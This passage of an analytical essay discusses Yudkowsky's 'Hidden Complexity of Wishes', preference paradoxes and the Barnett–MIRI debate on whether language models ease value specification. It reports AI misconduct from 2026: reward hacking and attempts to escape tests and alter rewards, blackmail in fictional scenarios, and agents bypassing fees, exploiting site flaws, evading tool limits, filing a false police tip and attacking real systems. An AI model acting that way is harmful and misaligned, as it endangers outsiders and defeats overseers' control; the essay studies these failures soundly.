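Yudkowsky would have the genie first ask whether the man wants his bias to count. If he does not, the term 4x drops out, and the remaining −5x² is highest at x = 0, which is equality. So the result depends on whether a want about wants is added to the sum like any other want or decides which wants the sum includes.

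Fred's hatred of Steve supports giving priority to a person's wants about their own wants. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. But wants about wants can be the mistaken ones. Suppose the woodcutter loves singing and wishes he didn't, because his father called it idle. The same rule would stop him from singing. If he knew more, he might lose the shame instead of the love of singing, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

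The worried participant also doubted that he had a stable utility function. Being told that a stranger was attractive would not make him care more about her, but seeing her would. A genie could therefore change what he wanted by choosing whom he met.

### Going round in a circle

He also wondered whether his preferences might form a circle. Suppose a wisher prefers a farm to a vineyard, a vineyard to a mill, and a mill to a farm. A utility function u that matched these preferences would have to satisfy

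u(farm) > u(vineyard) > u(mill) > u(farm)

This makes u(farm) greater than itself, which no number can be. The problem remains without numbers, because whichever option the genie picks, the wisher prefers another. An endless series of ever longer lives also has no best option, but here there are only three options.

The genie can break the circle by treating one of the preferences as a mistake.

| Preference dropped | Order that remains | Best option |
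|---|---|---|
| Farm over vineyard | vineyard, mill, farm | vineyard |
| Vineyard over mill | mill, farm, vineyard | mill |
| Mill over farm | farm, vineyard, mill | farm |

Any of the three can rank first, depending on which preference the genie treats as the mistake. He could drop the weakest preference, but if all are equally strong, he needs other evidence that one of them is wrong.

A parliament can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one version of the wisher ranks the options farm, vineyard, mill, another ranks them vineyard, mill, farm, and a third ranks them mill, farm, vineyard. Two out of three prefer the farm to the vineyard, two prefer the vineyard to the mill, and two prefer the mill to the farm. Trading votes might break the circle if the versions care about some comparisons more than others.

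Preferences can also change with the outcome. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer to be unmarried if he married, and married if he did not. A genie cannot give him an outcome that he will prefer once he has it. Loss aversion can cause the opposite problem, where a man wants to keep whichever option the genie gives him. Suppose a farm is worth 10 and a vineyard 12, and losses count double. If he has the farm, he won't swap, because he would lose 20 to gain 12. If he has the vineyard, he won't swap either, because he would lose 24 to gain 10.

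### Asking for chocolate

One reader of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objected that Yudkowsky's three kinds of genie leave out one who doesn't know what you want but can provide it if you ask. He gave the example of his mother when he was five. If he had asked her for whatever he should wish for, he would have got the wrong flavour of ice cream, so it was better to name the flavour.

Another reader replied that at worst he would have been a little disappointed. That defends the wish as safe, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but not as the best wish. Yudkowsky could also class the mother as a genie who is not very powerful. But the objector could imagine powerful genies, like many in fiction, who are safe only if you word your wish carefully. When someone answered that needing to speak carefully is a big risk, the objector complained that this made Yudkowsky's claim true by definition.

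The better wording depends on what the genie is good at and how badly things can go wrong. Suppose the right flavour is worth 10 and the wrong one 7, and a genie left to guess picks the right one 60% of the time. A powerful genie can cause a disaster worth −1,000. If the wisher names the flavour, the chance of disaster is 1%. If he leaves everything to the genie, the chance is 0.5% if the genie is a good judge of what people want and 2% if it is a poor one. He could also name the flavour and ask the genie to refuse the wish if the result would horrify him. Suppose a good judge would prevent 90% of the disasters by refusing and a poor one 10%, and a refusal is worth 0. The table gives the expected values.

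| Wish | Mother | Powerful, good judge | Powerful, poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What I should wish for" | 8.8 | 3.8 | −11.4 |
| "Chocolate ice cream" | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Chocolate ice cream, unless it would horrify me" | 10 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

The broad wish does worst with the mother and with the poor judge, which supports the reader's objection. It beats the plain request only when the genie is powerful and judges well. The request with a veto does at least as well as the others in every column, because the genie only has to recognize a disaster, not guess the flavour.

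A veto also lets the genie sometimes overrule the wisher. Yudkowsky is wary of one person overruling another. He thinks a friend should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he makes an exception for genies. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would explain that a wish was deadly, then grant it because Fred told it to stop arguing.

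## Whether a genie that understands plain speech solves the problem

Large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text, can follow plain English, which the Outcome Pump could not. If a man asks one how to save his mother from a burning house, it will probably tell him to call the fire brigade and is very unlikely to suggest blowing up the house. Since 2023, contributors to LessWrong have argued about whether this undermines Yudkowsky's warning about wishes.

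Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three tasks. Somebody has to write down an objective that judges any outcome correctly. The system has to understand what people want well enough to predict which outcomes would please or horrify them. It also has to act on what they want. A con man understands his victims' wishes in detail but has no intention of fulfilling them. The Outcome Pump acted faithfully on its objective, but its owner had written the objective badly and the pump had no model of what its owner wanted.

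### A judge that anyone can consult

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made the first task look easier than MIRI's researchers used to say it was. He was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as people would. Anyone could consult such a function, but a system that merely understands human values might lie or stay silent, so it is less useful to someone writing an objective. Barnett did not accuse the researchers of predicting that machines would fail to understand human values.

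Barnett gives several examples of MIRI treating this as hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. From this, Barnett inferred that people would soon be able to ask a model whether any outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". They would still have to get an AI to care about maximizing that function, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

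He used "adequate" to mean about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He defended this standard using Yudkowsky's own essay, which says that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements the wisher would make. He argued that those judgements are already in the wisher's head, so an ordinary person's values would be enough, and nobody would need to extrapolate what an improved humanity would want.

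Whether that standard is high enough depends on how many plans the genie considers. Suppose the judge is right about almost everything but gives top marks to one terrible plan in 10,000. The genie draws up plans independently and carries out the one with the highest mark.

| Plans considered | Chance that a terrible plan gets top marks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

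A person who thinks of three ways into a burning house can rely on this judge, but a genie that searches 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one that the judge gets wrong. Adding a second judge with independent errors would reduce the chance of finding a plan that both get wrong to about 0.1%. But two copies of the same model would probably share many errors, as copies of one wisher would share his temperament. Barnett's evidence comes from requests where the system considers few plans, most of them ordinary.

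### Knowing and caring

The usual reply to Barnett is "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. Bensinger imagines a man who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence cannot be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him. He overlooks that it could understand him perfectly and still pursue something else.

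Bensinger objects to the idea of telling the genie to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out, because programmers have to write this instruction into an early version, the "seed", which does not yet understand it. They would have to give it criteria for recognizing the right values, and if the criteria are slightly wrong, the seed will improve itself in the wrong direction. It may later see exactly where its programmers went wrong, but this gives it no reason to change. A MIRI paper that Barnett quotes makes a similar point about people, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

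Barnett reads the essay as a warning about a genie that cares too much about the goal its makers gave it and not at all about what they intended. This reading seems right. It means that in Bensinger's example the makers fail to write down their objective and the genie fails to act on their wishes. The example therefore supports Barnett's claim that MIRI thought it was hard both to specify an objective and to get an AI to act on its makers' wishes. The example also assumes that programmers write a utility function by hand, but language models don't acquire their behaviour that way.

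One of Barnett's critics restated the argument so that it applied to training. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, but bad preferences need not make it worse at either subject. Suppose developers want a system to value diamonds, but it comes to value calculating digits of pi. If it realizes that they reward it for producing diamonds, it will produce them as long as doing so helps it calculate pi, so training cannot distinguish it from a system that really values diamonds.

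Another reader replied that training discourages whatever behavior its designers choose to penalize. If a model learns never to lie, and so would give away a family hiding from the Nazis, the designers can correct that too. This is a good answer when they can see the mistake, but the system that values pi makes no visible mistake during training, so they have nothing to correct.

### What Yudkowsky says he meant

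In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objecting to people who cited it as a failed prediction about what machines could understand. He said that his central example would have been an AI if he had been writing about what AIs cannot do, and that his subject was the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to *want*. Some readers were unconvinced, and one still insisted on reading the essay as a parable about AI.

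Barnett answered that he had never confused wanting with understanding, and had said so several times in his post. He claimed that a reliable value function would make the complexity of human values matter much less. An AI's makers would only have to get it to care about "this function", which is simple to point to, instead of something as complicated as human morality.

Yudkowsky replied that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that cares about the button may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and they can use other software to help. He added that this was a different problem from the one he had said was getting easier.

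Complexity may matter less in this dispute than either of them suggests. If describing some values takes N bits, there are 2ᴺ descriptions of that length, and a process that picked one at random would hit the right one once in 2ᴺ tries. Even for values that took only 100 bits, that is about once in 10³⁰. Random choice would almost always miss quite simple values too, so the developers' ability to steer the process matters most. Even if Yudkowsky is right that human values are complex, we can't infer much from that about how hard it is to train a system to follow them.

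### Answers that resemble a person's

In January 2025, a LessWrong user asked whether language models had at least partly solved the problem of wishes. He thought they could explain how to save a grandmother from a fire without proposing anything outlandish. But no robot could carry out the rescue as safely as a firefighter, so he asked only whether good answers were evidence of progress.

One reply was that current models cope because their training data contain sensible solutions to such problems, whereas Yudkowsky's parable concerns systems that can find solutions no human has thought of. Another reply distinguished two things people might mean by a solution. If they mean that a model can answer questions about what we want, then an ordinary person already solved the problem, and we know that people's answers are a poor guide to their own wishes. If they mean that a model does a task much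 as a person would, that does handle the problem, but only while people use the model that way. Such a model resembles the quantilizer that chooses at random from everything a person might do, which rarely does anything dreadful because people rarely do.

According to the second reply, the protection could fail if many copies of a model worked together like a large organization and the copies in charge of the fire did not know that anyone was in the house. They might collapse the building to smother the flames. This would kill the grandmother, even though each copy acted sensibly on what it knew.

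This argument is testable. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If human-like habits keep a model safe, scoring it on results alone should weaken that protection.

### Training for the score

Each training task, or "environment", has a scoring rule, which is a wish in the sense used here. A model that gets a high score without doing the task as intended is *reward hacking*. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports the main figures from an August 2026 discussion of the problem by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month to review them. More than 10% of those in use had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings.

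Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or looked possible, to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward function, much as one might expect from Yudkowsky's button example. The same model before this training and the released models all behaved less dangerously.

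The review shows that writing objectives down is still hard in practice, even for a company whose models can discuss ethics fluently. It is weaker evidence against Barnett, because a model asked to look for faults in the scoring rules might have found many of them. The experiment is more relevant to the third task, because the model's behaviour changed a great deal even though, as far as anyone reports, it still knew English and what people object to.

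### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied training meant to have the opposite effect. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it has a strong goal that it could achieve by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tried several sets of training examples. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour for Sonnet 4.

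| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of temptations and used about one twenty-eighth as much text, although it never showed the model itself resisting temptation. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

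By default, models that chose blackmail often wrote out their reasoning first. In one sample from Kutasov and colleagues, the model writes that its plan could count as blackmail, then goes ahead for the sake of its assigned goal. This illustrates Bensinger's distinction, since the model could describe what was wrong with the act and did it anyway. However, the situation was invented, and the researchers think the model partly treated it as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

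The rewriting step supports Barnett's idea of a judge, because a model's judgement of what fits a written standard was reliable enough to train on, and leaving the step out raised misbehaviour from 1% to 19%. But the team also tried selecting examples with a preference model, a program that scores answers, which Anthropic used in its ordinary training. Those examples worked even less well than the ones in the second row. The team thinks the program's scores were a poor guide to how a model should behave in such situations. It would have been hard to tell in advance which of the two automated judges to trust.

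Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This fits the worry about diamonds and pi, because Sonnet's good behaviour on the test did not show how it would behave when circumstances changed.

Understanding and acting were partly linked, though. Models that remembered more of the constitution tended to do better on the blackmail test. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

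### Real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody intended. It sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a fee or access restriction, and using link shorteners to evade a limit on its own tools. The company says the effects were minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives enough detail to compare some of the cases with the three tasks.

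| Assignment | What the model did | What seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out example tasks on random web pages | Sent police a false tip through a form; its instructions did not forbid submitting forms | Writing the objective down |
| Fill in a form but stop before the final submission | Submitted it several times, expecting another page to appear | Understanding the website |
| Run a calculation on a university's public tool, which gave an error | Exploited a flaw to run it on the server | Acting within limits |
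| Obtain public data that carried a fee | Found a way to query the database without paying | Acting within limits |

The false tip is the closest to an old-fashioned genie story. The model followed its instructions, but they left out something any sensible person would have taken for granted. Adding "do not submit forms" would have prevented it, but Yudkowsky's wisher kept having to add patches like that. Barnett could reply that the same model, if asked, would very likely have said that sending the police a made-up tip was wrong. If so, it had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, and the false tip belongs with the last two cases.

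Anthropic calls most of these cases persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped and reported it. Mickey's broom also failed to stop, but it had no idea that anyone might mind. The model's motives are harder to determine, and iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to them.

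More serious incidents earlier in the year show that understanding and acting can be hard to separate. During security exercises, models attacked real computer systems after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. In at least one case, a real website had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic found two recurring faults: the models pursued tasks recklessly, and they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that one model, when questioned afterwards, described the target as something built for the exercise in 79% of its answers and as a real machine that the exercise included in the other 21%. The model never said that the target probably belonged to an outsider.

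Those beliefs were false, and contact with reality should have corrected them, but they also allowed the model to carry on with its task. If a system's goals can influence how it reads the evidence, it may understand well under ordinary conditions and still misunderstand when the truth would require it to stop.

These cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic selected them for being unusual. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rough estimate that attempts to get round restrictions occur in under 0.01% of the model's responses. That supports Barnett's view that models usually do what people mean, but long tasks involve many responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response were independent, a task with 1,000 responses would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one attempt. The attempts probably cluster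 in tasks where something has gone wrong, so the chance would be lower when everything works and higher when the model meets an obstacle.

### What both sides can accept

MIRI's researchers can accept that AI learned to understand language sooner than they expected and still keep their main argument. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Language models have since learned to understand English sentences without gaining that kind of control. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language skills so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

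Barnett can accept every case of a model that knew better. A year after his post, he said that his main point was about a fear from around 2015 that an AI would follow its instructions so literally that the result would be disastrous. He still thought this was a poor description of how language models behave. The cases from 2026 mostly support him on this point, since a model that gets round a fee has usually understood the request well enough. They give less support to his broader conclusion that alignment is easier than MIRI thought, because they show models overriding limits that they could probably have explained.

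The two sides still disagree about systems that search far more widely for plans than people do. One participant imagined a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases and lets its owner switch it off. Most people, he or she said, would naturally conclude that a substantial part of the problem had been solved. They would be right about the room, but a pessimist would answer that a room offers few plans nobody has thought of, so the robot's good behaviour there is weak evidence about a system that can find thousands of them.

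A genie that speaks has one advantage over the pump. The man outside the burning building can ask what it intends to do and what will happen to his mother before he lets it act. If the genie foresees the explosion and tells him the truth, he will learn about it in time to refuse.
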